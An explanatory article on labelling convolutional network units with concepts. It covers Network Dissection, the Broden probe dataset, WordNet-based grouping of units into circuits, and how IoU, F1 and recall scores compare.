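# Grouping Units of Convolutional Networks by the Concepts They Detect

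## Convolutional units, labelled images and concept hierarchies

A convolutional neural network is a computer model, used mostly on images, that turns a picture into a prediction through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer and passes the results on. The last layer's numbers are the prediction, such as a score for "kitchen" and another for "coast". A training procedure adjusts the rules for combining the numbers, using a large set of images with known answers, until the predictions are mostly right. Because nobody writes these rules, it is far from obvious what the numbers in the middle layers stand for, and researchers have to find out by experiment.

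One experiment compares where a component of the network responds in an image with where people have labelled a concept such as a cat or a roof. Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated this comparison in *Network Dissection* (2017). In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), Massidda and Bacciu added a database of word meanings, so that a component labelled "dog" in one layer and a component labelled "animal" in a later one could go into the same group. Their method needs the network's components, a set of labelled images and a hierarchy of concepts.

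### Units, activation maps and receptive fields

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue levels. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, called a filter or kernel, across this grid. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image contains the pattern the weights describe, such as an edge at a certain angle. The sums form a new grid, called the filter's activation map for that image.

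A layer has many filters, and each makes its own map. A unit is one filter together with its map (programmers call it a "channel"). Because the filter's weights are the same at every position, a unit that responds to a dog's ear in one corner of a picture will respond to the same ear in another. The filters of the next layer slide over all the maps at once, so a later unit can combine an ear in one map with a snout in another. Most of the older networks end in a few fully connected layers, which have no grid. A unit in these layers produces a single number for the whole image, and Massidda and Bacciu treat it as a convolutional unit with a one-by-one map.

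AlexNet, a 2012 network used in much of this research, shows how the maps change in size from layer to layer. The code that Bau and colleagues released gives it images of 227 by 227 pixels. Its first filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time (the stride), producing maps of 55 by 55 cells. Pooling layers then keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a map. They move two cells at a time, which roughly halves the map's width. After three rounds of pooling, the maps are 6 by 6 cells.

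The price of a coarser map is position, and what the network gets in exchange is context. The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect one cell of its map. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network whose layers follow one another in a single chain:

r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · (s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1))

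Here k_l is the width of the window in layer l, and the product multiplies the strides of all the layers before it. AlexNet's first convolution adds 11 − 1 = 10 to the sum. The pooling layer after it has a window 3 cells wide, and neighbouring cells are 4 pixels apart, so it adds (3 − 1) · 4 = 8. The receptive field at that point is 1 + 10 + 8 = 19 pixels wide. Each further stride multiplies what the later layers add, and by the last pooling layer the field is 195 pixels wide, which is most of the image's width. In deeper networks it becomes larger than the image. Araujo and colleagues calculate a width of 1,507 pixels for ResNet-152, which has 152 layers.

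These are upper limits. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured how much of the field matters in practice. They took the images that activated a unit most, made about 5,000 copies of each, covered a small patch at a different spot in each copy, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. The next table gives their results for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes.

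| Layer | Units | Activation map | Theoretical receptive field (pixels) | Measured receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 | 17.8 |
| Second pooling | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 | 37.4 |
| Third convolution | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 | 52.1 |
| Fourth convolution | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 | 60.0 |
| Last pooling | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 | 72.0 |

Pixels near the centre of the receptive field affect the cell more because more paths through the network connect them to it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this influence follows a bell curve and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical field.

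The smaller measured fields help with labelling units, since a cell that responded equally to everything within 195 pixels could hardly locate a cat. But a cell still corresponds only approximately to a patch of the image. People's labels follow the cat's outline pixel by pixel, while a 13 by 13 map divides the whole picture into 169 cells. To compare the two, one has to enlarge the map or shrink the labels, and Massidda and Bacciu acknowledge that this rescaling ignores some effects of stride and of the padding that networks add at the image's borders.

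### Broden, the labelled images

The images for this comparison form the probe dataset. Researchers run them through the network to see what each unit responds to, without training the network on them. Bau and colleagues assembled their probe dataset from five existing collections and named it Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled". Scenes came from ADE, objects from ADE and Pascal-Context, parts of objects from ADE and Pascal-Part, materials from OpenSurfaces, and textures from the Describable Textures Dataset.

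| Category | Classes | Average number of images per class | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | pixels |

Bau and colleagues put the total at 1,197 classes, although the six counts add up to 1,376. A likely reason is that one word can belong to two categories. For example, "door" can name an object in a room or a part of a car. The counts also depend on the edition and how the labels are counted. Massidda and Bacciu, for instance, work with 672 object labels.

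People drew most of the labels as outlines, but a program assigns the colour labels. It gives each pixel the most probable of eleven English colour names for its mixture of red, green and blue, using probabilities that other researchers had derived from pictures on Google Images. An image's concept mask marks the pixels labelled with a given concept. The mask for "cat", for example, is true on the cat and false everywhere else. Scene and texture labels have no outlines, so their masks cover either the full image or none of it.

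To merge five collections under a common vocabulary, Bau and colleagues reduced every label to an English word, joined synonyms, dropped positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 synonyms that were too general (in one collection, "machine" was a synonym for "car"). They kept only labels with at least 10 images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

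In Broden, the label "leg" is no longer specific to cats. According to Continental's *Broden*, a documentation page for software that reads the dataset, a person, a cat and a train all have a "head" in it. So a unit labelled "head" may respond to faces or to locomotives, and the label alone does not show which. Errors and gaps in the labels also affect what a unit appears to detect. Most obviously, a unit cannot match a concept for which Broden has no label.

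### ImageNet and Places365, the training images

The networks learned from other images. The version of ImageNet used in this research has 1.2 million images in 1,000 object classes, many of them animals. Places365 has 1.6 million images in 365 scene classes, such as kitchen, living room and coast. Places205, an earlier selection from the same collection, has 2.4 million images in 205 classes. Training on each dataset uses one class name per image and no outlines.

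In Places365, a photograph of a bedroom is labelled only "bedroom", with no label for the bed in it. If a unit in a network trained on these labels nevertheless responds where Broden's annotators outlined beds, the network learned to detect beds because doing so helped it recognise bedrooms. Massidda and Bacciu study three networks trained on Places365: AlexNet, ResNet and DenseNet.

### WordNet, the concept hierarchy

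Broden is a flat list of concepts. It doesn't record that "cat" and "dog" are more closely related to each other than to "ceiling", and it has no outlines for some broader concepts. Massidda and Bacciu took the relationships between concepts from WordNet, a database of English whose entries are meanings instead of words.

An entry in WordNet is called a synset, short for "set of synonyms", and groups the words that share one sense. The usual notation gives a word, its part of speech and the number of the sense, so dog.n.01 is the first noun sense of "dog". The first noun sense of "canine" is a tooth, and the second, canine.n.02, is the family of animals that includes dogs. To use WordNet, Massidda and Bacciu first had to attach each of Broden's object labels to a synset. They left out scenes, textures and colours to concentrate on concrete objects.

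Several kinds of relation link the synsets. The important one here is "is a", which linguists call hypernymy. Starting from dog.n.01 it leads to canine.n.02, then to carnivore.n.01 and on to animal.n.01. A second chain starts at cat.n.01, passes through feline.n.01 and meets the first at carnivore.n.01. (There are further levels between carnivore and animal, among them placental.n.01 and vertebrate.n.01.)

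Massidda and Bacciu define the relation using a concept's extension, the set of all things in the world that fall under it. Concept c specialises concept c′ exactly when the extension of c′ contains the extension of c. For example, "dog" specialises "canine" because every dog is a canine, and "canine" specialises "carnivore" because every canine is a carnivore. A pixel that shows a dog therefore also shows an animal, even if nobody labelled it "animal", so one can build a mask for "animal" by combining the masks for "dog", "cat" and any other animals people outlined. This expands the 672 object labels to 1,177 concepts.

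The links form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that each link points from a narrower concept to a broader one and no path along the links returns to its start. Unlike in a tree, a concept can have several parents. The graph organizes concepts by meaning rather than appearance. WordNet groups whales with mammals, for example, but a network that processes only pixels might treat them like sharks. Experiments are needed to determine whether the network's units follow the hierarchy.

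### From hand-labelled units to groups

People produced the first labels for units by looking at images. Zhou and colleagues compared two copies of AlexNet, one trained on objects from ImageNet and the other on scenes from Places205. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label each unit from the 60 images that activated it most, each cropped to the region responsible. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and sorted the theme into one of six kinds, from simple lines and colours to scenes. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images.

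In the last pooling layer of the scene network, 15 units responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, each to a particular kind of lamp. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the best clue to a scene (0.84) than with how often it appeared in the images (0.54). Of the layer's 256 units, 115 did not detect objects. In the same layer, the network trained on ImageNet had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs, such as bodies and legs.

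Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) remarked in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that hand labelling does not scale to networks with many more units. Network Dissection replaced the workers with Broden. People outline the concepts once, and a program can then score any number of units against them. In their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) call Network Dissection arguably the most prominent method of its type. They also describe later methods based on it. Some match concepts to weighted combinations of units, some match units to logical combinations of concepts, and others use a model trained on images and text together instead of outlines.

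Massidda and Bacciu criticised earlier methods for treating concepts as independent of one another. Under such methods, fifteen units labelled "dog" are separate findings, and a unit labelled "animal" appears no more closely related to them than one labelled "lamp". Massidda and Bacciu's own procedure uses WordNet twice, once to supply the missing masks and once to decide which labelled units belong together. The following steps show the procedure for single units, with cats and dogs as the example.

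1. Take a network that has finished its training, run Broden's images through it and record every unit's activation map for every image.
2. Give each unit a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations. In any one image, the locations above the threshold are the unit's activation mask.
3. Collect the concept masks. Those for "cat" and "dog" come straight from the labels; the mask for "animal" is the union of these two and of the masks of all other labelled animals.
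4. Score how well each unit's activation masks agree with each concept's masks, and keep the pairs that score above a cutoff. Suppose that this leaves one unit for "cat" and one for "dog" in an earlier layer, and one for "animal" in a later layer.
5. Link two pairs if one unit comes before the other in the network and WordNet places their concepts close enough together. "Cat" and "dog" sit in the same layer and get no direct link, but each may get a link to "animal".
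6. Treat every connected set of pairs as one group, which Massidda and Bacciu call a circuit, and estimate for each link whether the earlier unit raises or lowers the activation of the later one.
7. Set all the units of the group to zero and measure which classes the network now gets wrong. If the cat, dog and animal units matter in the way their labels suggest, a scene such as a pet shop should suffer more than a car park.

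## Scoring how well a unit matches a labelled concept

Network Dissection treats each unit as a tool for outlining one concept and measures how good the outlines are. It needs no retraining and no gradients, only one pass of each image through the network. For every unit, a program takes these steps:

1. Pool the values from every location of the unit's activation maps for all of Broden's images, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed.
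2. Enlarge each map to the size of the concept masks by bilinear interpolation, which gives each new pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. The value of a cell goes to the centre of its receptive field. The pixels that reach the threshold form the activation mask.
3. For every concept, count the pixels that the activation mask and the concept mask share, and the pixels that at least one of them covers. Add up each count over the images and divide the first total by the second. The result is the intersection over union (IoU).
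4. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04. Otherwise the unit gets no label.

Each unit needs its own threshold because an activation value that is common for one unit may be rare for another. With a fixed share of 0.5%, every unit's masks cover about the same total area. Zhou and colleagues take this share over the cells of the original maps, whereas *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (Zhou, Bau and Torralba, 2017) describes it as a share of the pixels after enlargement. The two thresholds can differ slightly because interpolation blends neighbouring cells.

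For the totals in step 3, Network Dissection counts only images that have at least one label from the concept's category. Broden's texture photographs, for example, have no outlines of objects, so a unit that fired on a dog in one of them would seem wrong. Because Network Dissection adds up pixels before dividing, a close-up of a cat affects the score more than a small cat in the distance.

Massidda and Bacciu keep the 0.5% threshold but assign each unit every concept that scores above the cut-off, not only the highest-scoring one. They also propose replacing IoU with a different score.

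### IoU, F1 and the recall score

Let M be a unit's activation mask for an image and L the mask of a concept. The sums below run over the images, and the vertical bars count pixels. The symbol ∧ means "in both masks" and ∨ means "in at least one".

IoU = Σ |M ∧ L| / Σ |M ∨ L|

F1 = 2 · Σ |M ∧ L| / (Σ |M| + Σ |L|)

recall score = Σ |M ∧ L| / Σ |L|

Recall is the share of the concept's pixels on which the unit fires. Precision is the share of the unit's active pixels that show the concept (Σ |M ∧ L| / Σ |M|). IoU and F1 are high only if both recall and precision are high.

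A small example from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows the difference. It scores whole images instead of pixels. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit for pets fires on the first three. The table compares four labels for this unit, with F1 calculated from the IoU.

| Label | Precision | Recall score | IoU | F1 |
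|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Precision cannot tell "pet" from the broader "animal", and the recall score cannot tell it from the narrower "dog" and "cat". IoU and F1 both single out "pet". (Readers who consult the paper will find the two names the other way round, because it treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

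There is no need to choose between IoU and F1. As Oikarinen and colleagues show, F1 = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), which rises whenever IoU rises, so the two always put labels in the same order. An IoU of 0.04 is an F1 of 0.077. The formulas also give a relation that is useful for reading published scores:

1 / IoU = 1 / precision + 1 / recall − 1

IoU can never be higher than the recall score, so at any one cut-off the recall score aligns at least as many concepts as IoU. Massidda and Bacciu found that it aligns more concepts than IoU in AlexNet as the cut-off varies.

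Massidda and Bacciu derive the recall score from a probabilistic model. They treat "the concept is here" and "the unit fires here" as two yes-or-no random variables and use the counts to estimate a likelihood, which is the probability that the unit fires given that the concept is present. They write it as L(Y = 1 | Z = 1), with the firing unit after the bar, so it is easy to misread as the probability of the concept given that the unit fires, which is the precision.

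### The highest scores a concept can reach

A mask of fixed size cannot match concepts of every size. Suppose a unit fires on a share m of the pixels and a concept covers a share c of the same pixels. Their overlap is at most the smaller of the two shares, and their union is at least the larger. This gives two ceilings:

highest IoU = min(m, c) / max(m, c)

highest recall score = min(1, m / c)

With m = 0.5% and a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, both ceilings are 0.1, even if every pixel the unit fires on shows the concept. The next table gives the ceilings for other sizes. Its last two columns show the precision a unit needs to pass the cut-offs Massidda and Bacciu used in one comparison, 0.04 for IoU and 0.2 for the recall score.

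| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest IoU | Highest recall score | Precision needed for IoU 0.04 | Precision needed for recall 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 1 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 1 | 4.6% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 1 | 7.7% | 20% |
| 2.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 23% | 100% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 42% | out of reach |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 100% | out of reach |

A unit that fired at random would cover 0.5% of any concept's pixels, so a recall score of 0.2 is 40 times what chance would produce. This threshold is strict for large concepts, because no unit can reach it for a concept that covers more than 2.5% of the pixels. It is very lenient for tiny ones. If a concept covers 0.02% of the pixels, a unit can score 0.2 even when more than 99% of its activity falls elsewhere.

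The IoU cut-off excludes concepts that cover more than 12.5% of the pixels or less than 0.02%. Between those limits, the two cut-offs are equally hard to pass for a concept that covers about 0.12%. The recall cut-off is easier to pass than the IoU cut-off for rarer concepts and harder for more common ones. Massidda and Bacciu report that the two cut-offs yield a comparable number of aligned concepts in ResNet-18, but the concepts should differ, with the recall score favouring rare ones.

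These ceilings assume that the unit fires on 0.5% of the scored pixels. Network Dissection sets the threshold on all of Broden but scores each concept on only part of it. If a unit fires on 1% of the pixels in that part, the ceilings for large concepts double.

### Unit 196 of ResNet-18

Massidda and Bacciu illustrate the difference with unit 196 in the last block of ResNet-18, the 18-layer version of ResNet. These are its five best concepts under each score:

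| Rank | By IoU | IoU | By recall score | Recall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | house | 0.098 | bandstand | 0.631 |
| 2 | shelter | 0.035 | pavilion | 0.568 |
| 3 | building | 0.031 | shed | 0.469 |
| 4 | roof | 0.025 | greenhouse | 0.403 |
| 5 | hovel | 0.021 | circus tent | 0.401 |

With a cut-off of 0.04, IoU gives the unit one label, "house". With a cut-off of 0.2, the recall score gives it at least five, all for particular kinds of structure. The two lists have no concept in common, but Massidda and Bacciu note that the ten images that activate the unit most contain concepts from both.

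The scores give a rough estimate of how the unit divides its activity between houses and bandstands. "Bandstand" is not in the IoU list, so its IoU is at most 0.021. Given its recall score of 0.631, the relation between the scores implies a precision of about 2% or less. "House" is not in the recall list, so its recall score is at most 0.401. Given its IoU of 0.098, its precision must be at least 11%. The unit therefore fires on houses at least five times as much as on bandstands, yet it covers a larger part of the bandstands. This is possible because bandstands take up so few of the pixels, at most about 0.017% by the same arithmetic.

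Scores for rare concepts are also less certain. Broden accepts a label with as few as 10 images, and only images that contain a concept contribute to its recall score. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that, on ResNet-50, the error of most scores was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so a score from 10 images would have about ten times the error of one from 1,000. A score of 0.631 for bandstands might change a good deal with another set of photographs.

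### Units that respond to several concepts

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several concepts, which may be unrelated. Zhou and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet, another image network, that fires on both white ellipsoids and jets. Massidda and Bacciu prefer the recall score mainly because they regard most units as polysemantic to a human observer.

For example, suppose a unit fires on 0.5% of all pixels, some of them on cats, some on cars and the rest on other things. Cats cover 0.05% of all pixels, and the unit fires on 30% of that area. Its recall for "cat" is 0.3, well above the cut-off. Its IoU is only 0.028, because the union includes everything else the unit fires on. Under IoU, the unit therefore doesn't get the label "cat", or the label "car" if the numbers for cars are similar. Recall doesn't depend on what the unit does outside the concept, so the unit can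 get both labels under recall.

Network Dissection keeps only the best label for each unit, so it would drop one of the two labels even if both passed. Part of the advantage that Massidda and Bacciu find therefore comes from allowing several labels, which is also possible with IoU.

But a long list of labels does not prove that a unit is polysemantic. Bandstands, pavilions, sheds, greenhouses and circus tents are all free-standing structures, and most have a conspicuous roof, so unit 196 may respond to one visual pattern for which Broden has five names. Massidda and Bacciu say the example confirms that the recall score suits polysemantic units better. The example shows that the score finds narrower concepts, but a convincing test would need a unit known to respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

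### How people rated the labels

A high score means that a unit matches Broden's outlines, but the resulting word may not make sense to a person. Zhou and colleagues examined whether these words make sense to people for all five convolutional layers of AlexNet.

Zhou and colleagues reused the phrases that Mechanical Turk workers had written for the earlier study of AlexNet. Each unit had phrases from three workers, who had also stated how confident they were. Zhou and colleagues kept the most common phrase, or the most confident one if the workers disagreed. Other workers then checked whether the phrase was valid, and only units whose phrase passed counted as interpretable.

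For these units, raters saw fifteen images with the relevant patches highlighted, together with a word or phrase, and voted yes or no on whether the word or phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from people and others from Network Dissection. Raters saw them in random order and didn't know which were which.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Yes votes for human descriptions | Yes votes for Network Dissection's labels |
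|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| Second convolution | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| Third convolution | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| Fourth convolution | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| Fifth convolution | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels did worse than the human descriptions in every layer, though the gap narrowed from 45 percentage points in the first layer to 20 in the last. In the fifth layer, automatic labels received 75% yes votes for objects but 39% for textures, whereas human descriptions of texture units received 96%. For scenes in that layer, the automatic labels scored slightly higher than the human descriptions, 86% against 81%, but this comparison covers only 21 units.

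Some disagreements are a matter of wording. Network Dissection labelled one fourth-layer unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people saw windows. In each case, both labels may describe the same pattern.

The design also favours the human descriptions. People wrote them after seeing the patches that activated the unit most, and the raters judged them on the same kind of patches, whereas Network Dissection chose its labels by agreement over the whole of Broden. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, object to human studies of this type because a unit's strongest activations may not represent the rest of its range. The raters measured precision on a few images, so they would have had no reason to reject "animal" for a unit that fires only on dogs.

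Zhou and colleagues encountered this problem when they looked at random weighted combinations of AlexNet's units. The top images for one combination consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the full dataset was lower than that of the best single unit for heads.

### The objection that the matches are weak

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds the scores of Network Dissection unimpressive. Even the best units shown as examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3, so that, as he puts it, the unit's activity and the human outlines match only to 30%. He adds that Bau and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.04 without explaining why, that few units in ResNet pass it, and that as many as 37 units share the label "airplane". (He also asks whether the units matter for the network's predictions, which only removal can test.)

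The ceilings account for part of this. A concept that covers 1.67% of the pixels cannot score above 0.3, and one that covers 5% cannot score above 0.1. For walls, skies or buildings, a low IoU may be due more to the 0.5% threshold than to the unit. But the ceiling for a concept that covers 0.5% is 1, well above 0.3. Zhou and colleagues report IoUs above 0.25 for buses and airplanes in DenseNet and ResNet. These scores could be nearly perfect or mediocre, depending on the area those objects cover, which for an IoU of 0.25 could be anything from 0.125% to 2% of the pixels.

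Describing an IoU of 0.3 as "30%" also makes the match sound worse than it is. If the two masks are the same size, 46% of each lies inside the other. IoU falls quickly with small position errors. If a copy of a square is shifted by a quarter of its width both sideways and downwards, it still covers 56% of the original, but the IoU is only 0.39. Errors of this size are likely when a program enlarges a 13-by-13 map and compares it with outlines drawn pixel by pixel.

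None of this justifies the cut-off of 0.04. For a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels, a unit can pass with only 8% of its activity on the concept. For a concept that covers 5%, it needs 42%. The same score can therefore mean a weak association or a fairly strong one, and Freiesleben is right that "detector" is a generous name for a unit that barely passes. Zhou and colleagues defend the cut-off on the grounds that changing it affects how many units count as detectors but not how networks rank. That justifies using it to compare networks, but not to label a particular unit.

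Freiesleben's remark that few units pass is harder to reconcile with the published counts. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on Places, Zhou and colleagues found 774 units that detected objects. If this is ResNet-152, the version they use elsewhere, the layer has 2,048 units and, counting only object detectors, 38% of them passed. In AlexNet, 81 of 256 units detected objects, or 32%. These fractions are not small, although many units share labels, and the 774 units in ResNet had only 84 different ones.

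### Recent work on choosing a score

For years, each labelling method used its own score, and it was unclear which scores were reliable. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores using two simple tests. The missing labels test deletes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds random labels until the concept is twice as large, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. A score passes if it falls noticeably for more than 90% of the units in every version of the tests. These versions cover real units from image and language models as well as idealised units. The table gives the results for real units.

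| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| Recall score | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

The recall score fails because removing half of a concept's labels at random barely changes it. If a unit fires on 60% of the concept's images, it will still fire on about 60% of the images that keep the label. Oikarinen and colleagues got almost the same results when they replaced the random additions with real broader categories.

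How serious this failure is depends on what the label is for. Oikarinen and colleagues want a description that tells people when a unit fires and when it doesn't, so they would consider "dog" too specific for a unit that responds to dogs or cars. Massidda and Bacciu want to list everything a unit responds to, which makes "dog" a correct entry. The recall score is defensible for such a list, but it is misleading if someone takes the top entry, such as "bandstand" for unit 196, as a description of the unit.

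A further experiment used units whose concepts are known, mostly in the final layer, where each unit stands for one class. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every combination of unit and label and checked whether the correct ones scored highest. A perfect result would be 1, and guessing would give almost 0. Correlation did best with 0.877. IoU and F1 both reached 0.814, and the recall score was close behind at 0.804. But final-layer units are trained to respond to a single class, so the result may not apply to hidden units that respond to several things.

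The correlation is Pearson's, between the unit's activation on each image and the presence of the concept. It uses the activations without a threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this explains its lead, since a threshold discards information and no single threshold suits all units. Using it in Network Dissection would remove the 0.5% rule and the ceilings derived from a mask of fixed size.

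Correlation is expensive to measure when people supply the labels, because they must judge every image. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate the cost at about $600 for one unit and one label. They also measured an error rate of about 13% among Mechanical Turk workers. At that rate, a single worker looking for a concept present in 1% of the images would wrongly report it about 15 times for each correct report. They therefore show people mainly the images likely to affect the result, and combine several answers using Bayes' rule, which takes into account how probable the concept was beforehand. Together these steps cut the cost by a factor of about 150. In their comparison of labelling methods, the best labels came from one that describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat.

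Kopf and colleagues avoid outlines and raters by generating the test images. They give a label to a text-to-image model, run the resulting pictures through the network and compare the unit's activations with those on ordinary photographs. One of their scores, the AUC, is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a photograph does. Another is the difference between the unit's average activations on the two sets. For final-layer units, the correct label had an AUC of 0.98 or more and a random label about 0.5. This shows that the AUC can be used to reject a wrong label, but doesn't show whether it works for one that is too narrow. Some of the photographs may also contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores of this kind fail the missing labels test, as the recall score does.

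No single score has replaced the others since. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) still treats IoU as the established measure and breaks it into smaller counts to search for better labels. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that labels can be checked against known class names only in the final layer, and uses an average activation rate for the layer before it. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) combines two scores on generated images with a correlation on real photographs. For the correlation, a model trained on images and text estimates how strongly each photograph shows the concept.

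## How the labelled images affect a unit's label

A unit's label depends on the probe dataset as well as on the unit, so it can change even when the network and the score stay the same. The dataset may lack a label for the right concept, people may have labelled the images wrongly, the images may differ from those the network was trained on, or noise may have altered them slightly. In Massidda and Bacciu's procedure, the label also determines which group the unit joins, so a wrong label can put the unit in the wrong group.

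### Concepts without a label

Zhou and colleagues warn that a unit will score poorly if it responds to something that Broden has no label for, even if its concept is clear to a person. The unit may get no label or the label of something similar.

The votes on AlexNet's units give a rough idea of how much this matters. The workers who described the units could write any phrase, while Network Dissection had to pick one of Broden's labels. If missing words are a problem, the automatic labels should do worst in the categories where Broden has few labels. The table gives the results for the fifth convolutional layer.

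| Category | Labels in Broden | Units | Yes votes for human descriptions | Yes votes for automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 11 | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Material | 32 | 8 | 100% | 75% |
| Texture | 47 | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Part | 234 | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Scene | 468 | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| Object | 584 | 114 | 90% | 75% |

The automatic labels trail by 25 to 57 percentage points in the three categories with fewer than 50 labels, and by at most 15 in the other three. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is weak. Most categories have only a few units, and the scene labels also do badly in the fourth layer (29% against 71%, for 14 units). Eleven colour names should also be enough for most colours, so the colour labels probably did badly for some other reason.

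Matching units to a concept that Broden lacks is expensive because, as *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (2019) points out, it requires additional labelled images or human annotation.

### A teddy bear unit in the animal group

A missing label can put a unit in the wrong group. Suppose a probe dataset of about 40 small images has 2 million pixels, and a unit fires on 10,000 of those pixels, or 0.5%. Half of the pixels it fires on show teddy bears, a quarter show dogs and the rest show other things. Teddy bears and dogs each cover 10,000 pixels in the whole dataset.

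| Concept | Pixels it covers | Pixels shared with the unit | IoU | Recall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| teddy bear | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| dog | 10,000 | 2,500 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Network Dissection labels the unit "teddy bear" if that label is on the list, and "dog" if it isn't. The score of 0.14 for "dog" is far above the cut-off of 0.04, so a reader would have little reason to suspect that a better label is missing. With the recall score and a cut-off of 0.2, the unit gets both labels if both are on the list, and only "dog" if "teddy bear" is missing. "Dog" alone is correct but incomplete, and it accounts for only a quarter of the unit's activity.

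WordNet places dogs under animals and teddy bears under toys. If a later layer has an "animal" unit, the procedure can link the teddy bear unit to it and group both with the cat and dog units. It cannot put the teddy bear unit in a group of toy units. The missing teddy bear masks also affect other labels. The mask for "toy" is a union of narrower masks, so it lacks all the teddy bears, and a later unit that responds to toys in general will get a lower IoU for "toy" than it would if the mask included them.

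The error then affects tests of the group. The teddy bear unit may hardly affect the animal unit, so detecting dogs would seem to contribute little to detecting animals. When researchers set the whole group to zero, the network may start to misclassify toy shops, and the researchers might conclude that it recognises toy shops by the animals in them. They could catch the mistake by looking at the images that activate the teddy bear unit most, since many would show teddy bears.

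### Wrong annotations

A concept on the list can still have bad masks. Annotators may overlook some of the objects or outline the wrong ones, and these two mistakes affect the scores differently. Suppose a unit has a precision of 6% and a recall score of 0.25 for some concept when the labels are correct. The next table shows how these scores change if annotators miss half of the objects at random, or if they find them all but add an equal area of wrong objects on which the unit never fires.

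| Labels | Precision | Recall score | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 6% | 0.25 | 0.051 |
| half of the objects missing | 3% | 0.25 | 0.028 |
| equal area of wrong objects added | 6% | 0.125 | 0.042 |

With cut-offs of 0.04 for IoU and 0.2 for the recall score, the missing objects make the unit lose its label only under IoU, and the wrong objects make it lose the label only under recall, so neither score is robust to all annotation errors. Rare concepts are the most vulnerable, because a single badly annotated image is a tenth of the data for a label with only 10 images.

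Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) reported in *Hide and Seek* that 27 of the 170 concepts (16%) in a dataset derived from Broden had incorrect annotations. This dataset uses image crops instead of the original Broden's pixel-level outlines. Each concept has one set of crops that should show it and another set that should not.

Tokas and colleagues found the errors while testing which concepts SigLIP failed to recognise. SigLIP is a model trained on images and text that represents both as vectors. For each concept, they measured how far every picture's vector pointed in the direction of the concept's name, and tested whether this separated the two sets of pictures. They expected poor results to be due to SigLIP, but when they looked at the pictures, they found that the labels were wrong. They dropped all 27 concepts, which include "eye", "mouth", "beak", "faucet", "clock", "bedroom" and "street",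 and worked with the remaining 143.

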